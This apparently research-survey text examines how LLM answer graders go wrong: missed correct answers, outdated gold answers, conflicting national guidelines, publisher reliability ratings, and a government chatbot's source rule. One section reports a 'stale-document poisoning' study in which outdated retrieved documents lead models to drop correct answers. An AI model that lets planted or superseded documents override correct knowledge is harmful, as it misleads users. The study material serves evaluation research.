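Their own grader, FactForm, builds on this result. It gives full marks for a match with the reference, minus a deduction if the answer also contains a factual error about what was asked. If there is no match, it uses a short note that a model has compiled from Wikipedia after seeing only the question, so the answer can't influence the evidence. On fresh EVOUNA answers, FactForm took an average of 0.08 points off a correct answer, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for three judges that saw only the references. It also gave wrong answers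 more points than the strictest of these judges did (an average of 0.07 compared with 0.03). The choice of corpus still affects grades, because Wikipedia determines which answers missing from the references FactForm accepts.

Errors that all point the same way can also distort decisions that seem unrelated to any single answer. Feng and colleagues studied how developers choose a rule for stating a model's confidence. Developers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the grade of 1 or 0, where lower is better. If rules a and b give answer i the confidences pₐᵢ and p_bᵢ, the true grade is Yᵢ and the grader assigns sᵢ, then the grader's mistakes change the difference between the two rules' scores by

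−2 Σ wᵢ (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of the answer. Take a correct answer to which a cautious rule gives 0.72 and a bold rule gives 1.00. With the right grade, the bold rule is better by 0.0784. If the reference list omits the answer, the grade is 0 and the cautious rule appears better by 0.4816. The shift is 0.56, as the formula predicts (2 × 0.28 × 1). Each wrongly rejected answer favours the rule that was less sure of it, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't make the errors cancel.

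In a pilot with 141 answers, strict string matching rejected 42% of the correct ones. Rules chosen using the string-matching labels scored 0.239 points better than the model's raw confidence on those labels, but 0.103 points worse on human labels. If the system answered only when its confidence was at least 0.8, these rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 questions than raw confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a difference in the same direction, but it was only 0.017 and could have been due to chance.

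### Answers that go out of date

A reference answer that was complete and correct when written can later become wrong. The SelfAware question set, released in 2023, gives China as the world's most populated country, although India has since overtaken it. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked how common this is in five widely used question sets. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. In July 2025, they ran an automated search for the current answer to each one, using Wikipedia first and the wider web when Wikipedia didn't cover it.

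Let y be the gold answer, y* the answer found by the search, and ŷ the answer of the model being tested. Jiang and colleagues define three measures over the time-sensitive questions:

- **Dataset Drift Score:** the share of questions with y ≠ y*, where the gold no longer matches the current answer.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate:** the share with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y, where the model gives the current answer and the gold marks it wrong.
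- **Temporal Alignment Gap:** the share with ŷ = y* minus the share with ŷ = y. It is positive if the model agrees more often with the search than with the gold.

The table shows the drift scores. The last column gives the outdated share of the whole set, which is each score multiplied by the share of questions that are time-sensitive.

| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive | Outdated among these | Outdated overall |
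|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers were outdated by this measure, but the outdated answers were a small part of each set. The problem is minor for a developer comparing two models on all of TriviaQA, but serious for anyone who grades or trains a model mainly on current affairs.

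Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on time-sensitive questions. Depending on the model and question set, the models gave a current answer that was marked wrong on 7.6% to 24.1% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five sets and was a close second to Qwen2.5-14B on the fifth, SelfAware. It also gave the largest share of current answers on every set, so outdated references tended to penalise the most up-to-date model most. The Temporal Alignment Gap was positive in 70% of the comparisons.

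The drift scores may be too high. People who checked 105 of the search results judged 89.5% of them accurate. If the other tenth are wrong and therefore don't match gold answers that are still correct, they inflate the score. A rough correction lowers the figure for Natural Questions from 24% to about 15%. The score also doesn't separate answers that have become outdated from those that were wrong at release, or from those for which the annotators and the search relied on different authorities. Age alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Natural Questions is four years older than SelfAware but has less drift.

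The drift score of 64% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the search on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where its answer was marked wrong against the gold answer. It therefore agreed with both on the remaining 60.7%, so the search and the gold answers should match at least that often, but the drift score implies that they matched on only 36.2%. The same contradiction appears for all eight models, assuming that the paper's tables describe the same answers. An AI judge made each comparison separately and may have treated a bare "yes" and a longer retrieved answer as different facts. If its comparisons with the models' answers are the reliable ones, at most 39% of the gold answers to these questions were outdated.

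Question sets designed to be current have the same problem. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, combined questions about rapidly changing facts from three such sets and manually verified the reference answers. Changes in the world caused 86% of the annotation errors they found. In 76% of the errors, the answer had changed, and in another 10%, the page cited as evidence no longer supported it. This suggests that most errors in such sets come from outdated answers or evidence, which a new search could correct.

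Repairing outdated reference answers on time requires knowing how long each answer will last. If an answer changes at a steady rate of once every four years on average, the chance that it is outdated after one year is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%. An answer that changes once a month on average is practically certain to be outdated by then. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduces RecencyQA, a dataset that sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from those whose answers change within an hour to those whose answers never change. For 1,121 of the questions (28%), the rate depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but does not change between them. Updating a whole dataset once a year would therefore be unnecessary for some questions and too infrequent for others.

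The labels in RecencyQA are also a gold reference, and a language model produced them. Piryani and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify each question 13 times and used the most frequent class. With 13 votes over 12 classes, some class must get at least two votes, but this does not guarantee the strict majority they claim. People who checked 240 questions agreed with the chosen class 76% of the time, or 81% if a neighbouring class also counted. Piryani and colleagues publish all 13 votes, so users can see where the votes were split.

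When six other models classified the questions without examples, they matched the label for 29% to 40% of them and came within one class for 60% to 76%. A developer who let a judge decide when a reference had expired would therefore be relying on a fairly weak skill.

### Outdated documents

Replacing stored answers with a live search doesn't remove the problem of outdated answers, because old pages stay online. BoolQ pairs each question with a passage from the time the dataset was made. When Jiang and colleagues included that passage in the prompt, it drew one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, back towards the old answers, and the model's Temporal Alignment Gap went from +2.7 to −12.2 points.

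*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studied this effect with 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which official sources supported one answer and later supported another. For example, US courts deferred to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws for four decades, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. The researchers first asked a model each question without documents. They then gave it an outdated document and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong.

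When shown an outdated document with no instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Greater knowledge didn't prevent this, as GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they treated old and new evidence much the same way.

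These models were answering questions, not grading, so a judge might behave differently. But a search-grounded judge usually has instructions to score an answer against the evidence, which is closer to the most harmful condition. If it behaves the same way, it will mark a current answer wrong whenever the search returns the old guideline. A source rating wouldn't help, because both versions come from official sources and may be on the same website.

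For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the same document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. The models could apply a stated expiry date but rarely inferred one, and few web pages state when their advice expired.

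Preferring the newest page would fix many of these cases, but not all. Hu and colleagues tested models on several kinds of misleading documents, including old claims that an unreliable site had republished with a new date, and recent pages about a slightly different question, such as a US record instead of a world record. They found that tests in which the only misleading documents are outdated ones make the task look much easier than it is. This rule also works only if official advice changes for good reasons, which critics of the revised US vaccine pages dispute.

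When one authority reverses its advice, another may not have changed its own, which leaves the correct answer in dispute. The benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues treats the later answer as correct. That is right for a Supreme Court ruling, which binds every lower court in the country, but no medical body's advice binds those in other countries.

### One question, two national guidelines

National health authorities give different answers to the question "At what age should a woman at average risk of breast cancer start routine mammograms?" In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose recommendations guide American doctors and insurers, recommended screening every two years from age 40. That same year, England's National Health Service invited women every three years from age 50. An annotator could write either age into a gold reference and cite a national health authority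 for it.

| Model's answer | Gold from the US panel, 2024 | Gold from the English programme, 2024 | Gold from the US panel, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From age 40" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "From age 50" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same answers receive opposite grades under the two 2024 references, though neither reference contains an error. The bodies may weigh false alarms against prevented deaths differently. Editing one reference to match the other would only change which country's policy the reward favours.

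The last column shows how hard it is to recognise the dispute from the grades alone. Until 2024, the US panel recommended routine screening from 50 and left the decision in a woman's forties to her and her doctor. A grader using a reference based on that older advice would reject "from age 40", just as it would with the English reference. The old American reference is outdated and should be replaced, while the English one reflects current advice in another country. A drift score like the one Jiang and colleagues use would count both as outdated if the search returned the new American recommendation, and neither if it returned the English page.

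A grader like FactForm would reduce the conflict but not treat the two answers equally. If the annotator happened to write down the English policy as the reference, "from age 50" matches it and normally gets full marks, regardless of the note from Wikipedia. "From age 40" doesn't match, so its grade depends on that note. It can still get full marks if the note includes both countries' policies, but it gets close to zero if the note includes only the English one.

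The dataset's creators could leave the question out of the score, as Scales and colleagues do with debatable answers. They could also accept both ages, or settle the answer by rewriting the question to name the country and the year. Rewriting works well for a test, but a woman in Leeds who asks an AI system when her screening starts is unlikely to name a national authority. A model trained only on the rewritten questions would get no practice working out which country's advice she needs.

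## Comparisons of source reliability ratings

A developer who wants a grader to prefer reliable websites can use scores that rating firms publish for thousands of sites, or get ratings from a crowd or an AI model. These raters agree well on which sites are very bad, although they could all be wrong. They agree much less on how to order the respectable sites, so the choice of rater matters more there.

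### How NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate sites

The company NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100 on nine weighted criteria. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes these criteria, which include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. Researchers usually treat sites that score below 60 as unreliable. NewsGuard's product page, *News Reliability Ratings*, claims that the ratings cover more than 35,000 sources and names AI providers among their users.

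Much of the NewsGuard score measures conduct, such as whether a site discloses who owns it, so a site can lose points without having published anything false. This is reasonable in a guide for readers, because open sites are probably more careful, but such conduct is indirect evidence about which of two documents gives the right inflation figure.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is an independent website founded by Dave Van Zandt. It rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale, on which 7 or more means "low" or "very low". It rates political bias separately, considering issues such as abortion, taxes, gun rights and immigration (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024, *LLMs Left, right, and center*). A third rating, for credibility, combines factual accuracy, bias, and traffic and longevity (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding AI Judgment*).

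The credibility rating is the riskiest of the three for a grader because an accurate newspaper can score lower for having a strong editorial line or for being new. The factual rating is the better choice for a developer who wants only accuracy.

MBFC's database also contains more right-leaning sites than left-leaning ones. MBFC says the list was mostly balanced until MBFC began accepting user requests, which are generally for right-leaning sites. The number of low-rated sites that lean right is therefore weak evidence about either the sites or the rater.

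### Agreement among expert ratings

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains. The sets come from NewsGuard; MBFC; Ad Fontes Media, whose analysts from the left, right and centre rate individual articles; a panel of eight professional fact-checkers; the Iffy index of unreliable sites; and a compilation of existing lists by Lasser and colleagues. The study rescales every set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

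The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The lower correlations are probably due in part to the Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites. Lin and colleagues gave every unlisted site a score of 1, so whatdoesitmean.com received 1 from Iffy, 0.11 from MBFC and 0 from the fact-checkers.

The table gives some of their examples. NewsGuard allows the publication of only a few of its scores.

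| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| USA Today | withheld | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Common Dreams | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

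All the raters put the New York Times above Breitbart. But MBFC and Ad Fontes put USA Today above the New York Times, while the fact-checkers put USA Today well below it. If those two papers conflicted, a grader would side with one or the other depending on which list it used, even though the lists correlate.

Cut-offs make the differences between ratings larger. If a developer admits only sites that score at least 0.60, Fox News is included under Ad Fontes's ratings but excluded under the other four sets. The Chicago Tribune is included under every set except the fact-checkers'. Lin and colleagues warn that the scales aren't interchangeable. About 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated score below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because the two rated different selections of sites.

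The six sets are also not fully independent, which is an example of the copying problem in truth discovery theory. The Iffy index takes its entries from MBFC's low-credibility ratings. MBFC relies on fact-checkers affiliated with the International Fact-Checking Network, and the panel of eight came from the same network.

Lin and colleagues combined the sets into a single score for each domain. Most of their grid of ratings was empty (the fact-checkers had rated only 60 sites), so they used a machine-learning method to fill the gaps. They ran it with several settings and kept the version in which the sets correlated most strongly, which favours agreement. They report that one underlying dimension explains 68% of the variation, but several of the 16 columns they analysed are averages or minimums of other columns, which probably raises this figure too. Neither problem affects the correlations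 between the original ratings.

Later lists build on this work. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines existing ratings into scores for 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. According to its technical appendix, the compilers gave the maximum score to every website they could identify for universities in a ranking of the world's top 1,000, whatever its pages contain, an assumption that could go unnoticed. If a developer checks one of these lists against another and finds close agreement, the reason may be only that both use the same ratings.

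Ratings of publishers depend in part on verdicts about individual claims, where fact-checkers mostly agree. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reviews several comparisons. In one, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker gave the same verdict on 49 of the 77 statements both had examined (64%). In another, Snopes and PolitiFact differed on 228 of 749 shared claims, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for the different rating scales. Many apparent disagreements are therefore about whether to call a claim "false" or "mostly false".

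These comparisons cover only claims that two organisations chose to check. In the dataset that Altuncu and colleagues built from 39 organisations, 7,327 of 118,112 claims (6%) overlap with another organisation's. Fact-checkers could agree on every shared claim and still check one side's outlets more often. Suppose two outlets each get 5% of their statements wrong, and fact-checkers examine 200 statements from the first and 40 from the second. The first would fail about ten checks and the second about two. A rater who counted failures without dividing by the number of checks would rate the first outlet much worse.

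### Politically balanced crowds

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked nearly 2,000 Americans, in two surveys, how much they trusted 60 news sites. The list had 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 that published fake news. The researchers averaged the ratings of Democrats and Republicans separately and gave the two averages equal weight. They compared the result with the trust ratings of eight professional fact-checkers, the same panel that Lin and colleagues later used.

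The correlation between the fact-checkers' ratings and the politically balanced crowd's ratings was 0.90. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but in the balanced ratings every mainstream outlet scored above every hyperpartisan or fake site, with one exception in the first survey. Nieman Lab reports that this also held among the most ideological participants. MIT News notes that the result challenges the claim that fact-checkers have strong political biases. If the fact-checkers had simply favored outlets on their own side, half of a balanced crowd should have disagreed with them.

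This is good evidence about the broad division between newspapers and fake news sites, but weaker evidence about the order within each group. If two raters agreed on which 20 sites belong at the top and which 40 at the bottom, but each ordered the sites within those groups at random, their rank correlation would still average 0.67. The observed 0.90 is a different kind of correlation, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a large part of the agreement probably comes from the division itself. MIT News makes a similar point, that crowds would probably be less useful for finding the very best sources.

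The crowd's judgement also depended on familiarity. When Pennycook and Rand dropped the ratings of people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad, because people distrust sites they have never heard of and most fake news sites are obscure. Distrusting unfamiliar sites works on a list of famous newspapers and obscure fake news sites, but it would penalise a small specialist publication or a foreign statistics office, which is often the best source on a narrow question.

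### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly let the judge rate sites itself, as DREAM does, instead of using lists of trusted sources. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with the experts'. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked them to rate each site reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. An earlier draft of the paper, *Decoding AI Judgment*, covered three of the six models.

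The models flagged as unreliable between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates that way. They did worse on the sites NewsGuard rates reliable. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, so a grader that used either model as a filter would discard about a third of the sites NewsGuard approves. Among the 916 sites that MBFC had also rated, the models often matched MBFC on more than 90% of those with high or low credibility. The models disagreed with each other about medium-credibility sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of these unreliable.

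The errors also varied with the sites' political orientation. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of political orientation and NewsGuard verdict. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, all six models rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers suggest that the models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites, rather than showing partisan preference, because extreme rhetoric and misinformation often appear together with right-wing vocabulary in the training data. The repeated use of keywords such as "trump" and "deep state" in the models' reasons for calling a site unreliable fits this explanation.

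The models may also have rejected more right-leaning sites because the ones NewsGuard approves tend to score just above its cutoff of 60, where any rater would reject more of them. Comparing yes-or-no verdicts can't rule this out, but matching sites by their exact NewsGuard score could. Either way, replacing NewsGuard with one of these models would be a poor answer to a complaint that NewsGuard is unfair to the right, because the models were harsher on right-leaning sites.

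The models' ratings seem to depend largely on the reputation they already associate with a source's name, since seeing its homepage added little. When Loru and colleagues gave the models only the web address, Gemini's F1 score against NewsGuard fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77.

The same paper reports a result that contrasts with the success of the balanced crowd. Fifty Italian volunteers inspected news sites, read up to two articles on each and then judged their reliability. On the 27 sites that the researchers could also run through a Gemini-based system, the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The sample is small, and the experiment collected few opinions per site, whereas Pennycook and Rand averaged hundreds. But the result suggests that the crowd's 0.90 came from averaging and name recognition, and that ordinary readers can't reliably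 tell a good outlet by looking at it.

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer have made the broadest comparison of model and expert ratings. In an early version, they asked ChatGPT to rate more than 7,000 domains by name, allowing it to say when it didn't know a site. Its ratings correlated at 0.54 with the combined expert scores from Lin and colleagues. They later tested nine models, whose ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only at about 0.50 with the experts' ratings, according to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026). Larger models tended to decline to rate obscure sites, smaller ones made more mistakes, and the models rated left-leaning sites as more credible.

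The first two figures are informative together. If the only thing two models had in common were the quality that the experts measure, and each correlated with the experts at 0.50, they should correlate with each other at about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The observed 0.79 is far higher. Holding the expert ratings constant leaves a correlation between the models of

(0.79 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.72.

The models' ratings have much in common that the experts' ratings don't share. Overlap in the models' training text is a simpler explanation than the models all picking up something true about the sites that the experts missed. A developer who asked three models to vote on a publisher would therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

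Models match expert judgements of political lean more closely than judgements of quality. Hernandes and Corsi found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's and MBFC's placements of sites on a seven-step scale from far left to far right, although GPT-4 declined to classify about two thirds of the 5,877 sites. On average, GPT-4 placed outlets only 0.08 of a step further left than MBFC did. These figures understate the uncertainty about where the centre lies. GPT-4 called *The Economist* centre-right, MBFC calls it centrist, and two other rating services place it slightly to the left.

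### The masthead and the article

A publisher's rating is useful only when nobody can check the article itself. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether models let the rating override an article they can read. The researchers rendered short news articles as screenshots, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked models that process images and text whether the page was a credible news source.

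For the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, swapping the outlet's name moved the answer from strongly yes for the *New York Times* to strongly no for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's ratings, but with only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Liao and Cao had picked four outlets with high reputations and four with low ones. A model that separated the two groups correctly but ordered the outlets within each at random would average a correlation of 0.76 (ignoring ties), so the study provides almost no evidence on whether models can rank good newspapers. One visible error was in the lower group, where the model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while MBFC rates the *Mirror* higher.

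The researchers tested the effect of content by writing two versions of each article with the same facts. One version cited named people and public records, and the other cited anonymous sources in sensational language. The readings below are the model's average scores, converted into the probability of answering yes rather than no.

| | Average score (log-odds) | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
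| High-reputation name, poor sourcing | +1.58 | 83% |
| Low-reputation name, good sourcing | −1.00 | 27% |

The outlet's name counted about 1.8 times as much as the article's sourcing. The model could still identify the sourcing: when Liao and Cao asked only whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended on the text and not the name. Telling it to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the name's effect by 89%. In four of the seven models tested, the web address alone outweighed the sourcing. This matters for graders like VeriScore, whose judge receives a link with every search result.

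It is sensible to give some weight to the publisher's name, since an editor has usually vetted a famous newspaper's anonymous source and a tabloid can invent a public record. But the judge in the experiment was asked whether the page was a credible news *source*, which invites an answer about the publisher. A judge might rely less on the name if asked whether a particular claim is true.

### Wikipedia's source list and the charge of bias

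Editors of the English Wikipedia keep a public list of publications they repeatedly argue about and rate each from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally not cite it. They deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017. The ratings come from discussions among volunteers, not from a scoring formula, and one publication can have different ratings for different subjects.

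Graders that check claims against Wikipedia, such as FActScore, implicitly rely on its editors' list of source ratings. If the editors exclude a publication, facts that only it reported will tend to be missing from Wikipedia, and the grader will mark down answers that include them.

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger, investor David Sacks and Elon Musk all argue that the list and similar ratings favour the political left. Sanger proposes abolishing source blacklists, among other reforms, and Musk's company has built Grokipedia as a rival to Wikipedia. Defenders answer that the ratings track accuracy, and they cite the balanced crowds as evidence that people of both parties rank sources in much the same order.

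Measurements support part of the criticism. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza analysed a dataset of nearly 30 million citations in English Wikipedia and found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news sources it cites. The lean remained after they controlled for the outlets' factual reliability, so editors' avoidance of unreliable sites doesn't fully explain it. This doesn't show that the source list causes the lean. Editors may cite whatever they read, or left-leaning outlets may publish more of the free, detailed reporting that an encyclopedia needs. A lean in the sources also doesn't mean that the articles contain errors.

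The balanced crowds are a weaker defence against the charge of political bias than they look, because a moderate political penalty barely lowers a correlation. Suppose that accurate ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, and a biased rater copies them but subtracts 0.15 from every right-leaning site. If half the sites lean right and are on average as reliable as the rest, the biased ratings will still correlate with the accurate ones at 0.97. Yet the penalty would move a site from 0.70 to 0.55, below the usual NewsGuard cut-off. A correlation of 0.90 could therefore occur with no bias or with enough bias to decide which newspapers a grader may read. The crowd study does largely rule out the stronger complaint that the difference between mainstream and fake news is itself a partisan invention.

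### Accuracy or shared assumptions

Agreement among raters can't by itself show that their ratings are accurate, as explained earlier. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining scores reduces bias specific to one rater but not bias that all the raters share. Most of the raters here are journalists or fact-checkers who apply similar professional norms, or models trained on text in which those norms are common.

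Eldifrawi and colleagues collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and had Llama 3.3 assess each article for factual accuracy without telling it where the article came from. A simple classifier then used each site's shares of factual, mixed and misleading articles, with more weight on recent ones, to predict the site's five-level factual rating from MBFC. It was right for 95% of the sites. So MBFC's ratings reflect something in the articles and not just reputation, which supports the defenders.

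But the classifier was trained on MBFC's labels, and Llama checked the articles against Google results. If Google gives high rankings to the same outlets that MBFC approves of, an article that departs from their reporting will look misleading even when it is right. The experiment removes the publisher's name from the article but doesn't change how the evidence is chosen.

Other studies have the same difficulty because they also use raters' judgments as the benchmark. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* had participants rate single articles instead of whole outlets, with each person rating 20 of 207, but compared their ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Nieman Lab describes a study that tried using the political diversity of a site's audience, which no rater controls, as a signal of reliability. The researchers measured it from the browsing of 6,890 Americans,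 then tested it against NewsGuard's scores for 3,765 sites.

A better test would start with a random sample of checkable statements from each outlet, so that nobody's interest in a story decides what gets examined. Checkers who can't see the publisher would compare the statements with primary records such as court filings, official statistics and full transcripts, or with events that have since happened. Researchers could then fit

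rating = α + β × (error rate) + γ × (political lean).

γ measures how much the ratings of two outlets with the same error rate differ because of their politics. It should be close to zero if the ratings depend only on accuracy. The method does not detect when an outlet misleads by leaving things out while printing only true sentences, and people who disagree politically will also disagree about which omissions matter.

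The other obstacle is the amount of checking required. Distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 8% takes about 1,050 statements from each outlet, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eldifrawi and colleagues had an average of 84 articles per site. Testing for a political penalty across the whole list takes fewer statements per outlet than ranking two newspapers, because researchers can pool outlets. With 100 outlets on each side, 11 statements from each would give about the same total, though researchers would need more in practice because errors cluster within outlets.

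## Deployed systems when official sources disagree or change

Public chatbots and AI search assistants have to choose between sources on live questions, and outsiders can see the result. They aren't graders, though, and their answers don't show what reward any model received in training. America.gov, a US government chatbot, is a useful case because its designers restricted it to official sources and, when asked, it described a rule for choosing between them.

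### America.gov and its stated rule

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point for federal services. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, draws on about 29,000 government websites, and promises "simple answers only from official government sources". CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published the next day, reports on its answers to 37 questions.

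Many of the answers were good. The chatbot told a user with chest pain and a numb left arm to call 911, and it explained Medicare enrolment windows and Medicaid appeals. Official sources mostly agree on these topics. The chatbot's Spanish answers matched its English ones.

When asked how it chooses between official pages that disagree, the chatbot said it prefers "the agency that runs the program for a final determination", then "the most recent official source". CBS News calls the rule sensible because agencies usually update a page when the science or the policy changes.

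The rule was harder to apply to the question of whether vaccines cause autism. In November 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a change to a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) web page, which now reads, "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim." Other CDC pages still report that studies find no link. The chatbot first told the user that CDC pages conflict, then quoted both versions and cited health officials in New York and Colorado who consider the new wording inconsistent with the research. It added that it could not verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine.

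The chatbot described the official record fairly, and it did better by not applying its stated rule. The same agency runs both pages, so they tie on the rule's first test, and the second test would pick the revised page if it was the newest.

In an answer about insulin, the chatbot departed from the rule in the other direction. It described a $35 monthly cap that applied to "participating plans", which is how a voluntary Medicare pilot worked from 2021, but Congress extended the cap to every Medicare drug plan in 2022. Preferring the newest official source would have given the right answer, so either the search didn't return the law or the model didn't use it. The experiments with invented sources found that a model's stated preference between sources can be a poor guide to its behaviour, so the rule America.gov gave may sound plausible without describing how it chooses sources.

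When a system only reports that official pages conflict, it also gives the reader no assessment of the evidence. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a University of Pennsylvania research centre in which ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the measles vaccine does not cause autism. ChatGPT isn't confined to government pages, which may explain the firmer answer. The question was also narrower, covering one heavily studied vaccine rather than all vaccines.

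### The newborn hepatitis B dose

The chatbot's most serious error was about the hepatitis B shot at birth. In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on vaccines, and appointed replacements. That December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that every newborn get the shot, and the CDC followed the vote. On 5 January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

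The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts, set aside the committee's votes, and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. The earlier schedule, with the birth dose for every newborn, took effect again.

More than six months later, CBS News asked America.gov three differently worded questions about the birth dose. All three answers directed the user to the December 2025 fact sheets from the CDC and its parent department, and none mentioned the court order. The chatbot also presented the January schedule without saying that the court had blocked it.

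CBS News attributes the error to the chatbot's preference for the newest page. That explanation fits, but the chatbot would have given the same answers if its search had never retrieved the order. Fixing the first problem would require changing that preference, while fixing the second would require adding court records to what the chatbot can find or putting a notice on the December page.

The government's appeal does not directly contest the restored recommendation, though CBS News's mention of it could suggest that the recommendation is still in doubt. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reported for Reuters that the administration is challenging only the block on the 13 appointees, not the rulings on the schedule or the votes. At a hearing on 6 October, some appeals judges doubted whether Murphy had justified blocking the appointees.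 If the court reverses him on that point, Kennedy could rebuild the committee, and it could vote on the birth dose again.

The committee hadn't met by mid-November. In *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a commentary that favours faster changes to the schedule, Jaxen reports three cancelled meetings and says the next is in February 2027. Jaxen also confirms that the appeal doesn't affect the schedule or the votes. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* adds that Kennedy has seated no replacements, although the CDC has opened nominations.

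According to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*, the president responded to the legal setback with a newer official text, an executive order that recommends fewer vaccines for most children and asks parents and doctors to space them out. He signed it in August, five months after the court ruling.

### The same rule in a grader

The following is an inference about a hypothetical grader. It scores one fixed answer, "The CDC recommends a hepatitis B shot at birth for every newborn", and gives 1 if the source selected by its rule agrees and 0 if it doesn't. One version of the grader follows the rule that America.gov described. The other drops that rule's preference for the responsible agency and uses the newest official text of any kind, including court orders.

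| Date of grading | Birth dose recommended for every newborn? | Responsible agency first, then newest page | Newest official text of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Late December 2025 | No | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Yes | 0 | Depends on how the judge reads the August order |

In April the first version rejects a correct answer. Adding court records to the corpus wouldn't help, because the rule ranks the agency that runs the vaccine programme above a court. The second version grades the answer correctly in April but could fail in September, when the newest official text is an executive order in favour of fewer vaccines. A grader might take that order as contradicting the answer, although the birth dose was still recommended.

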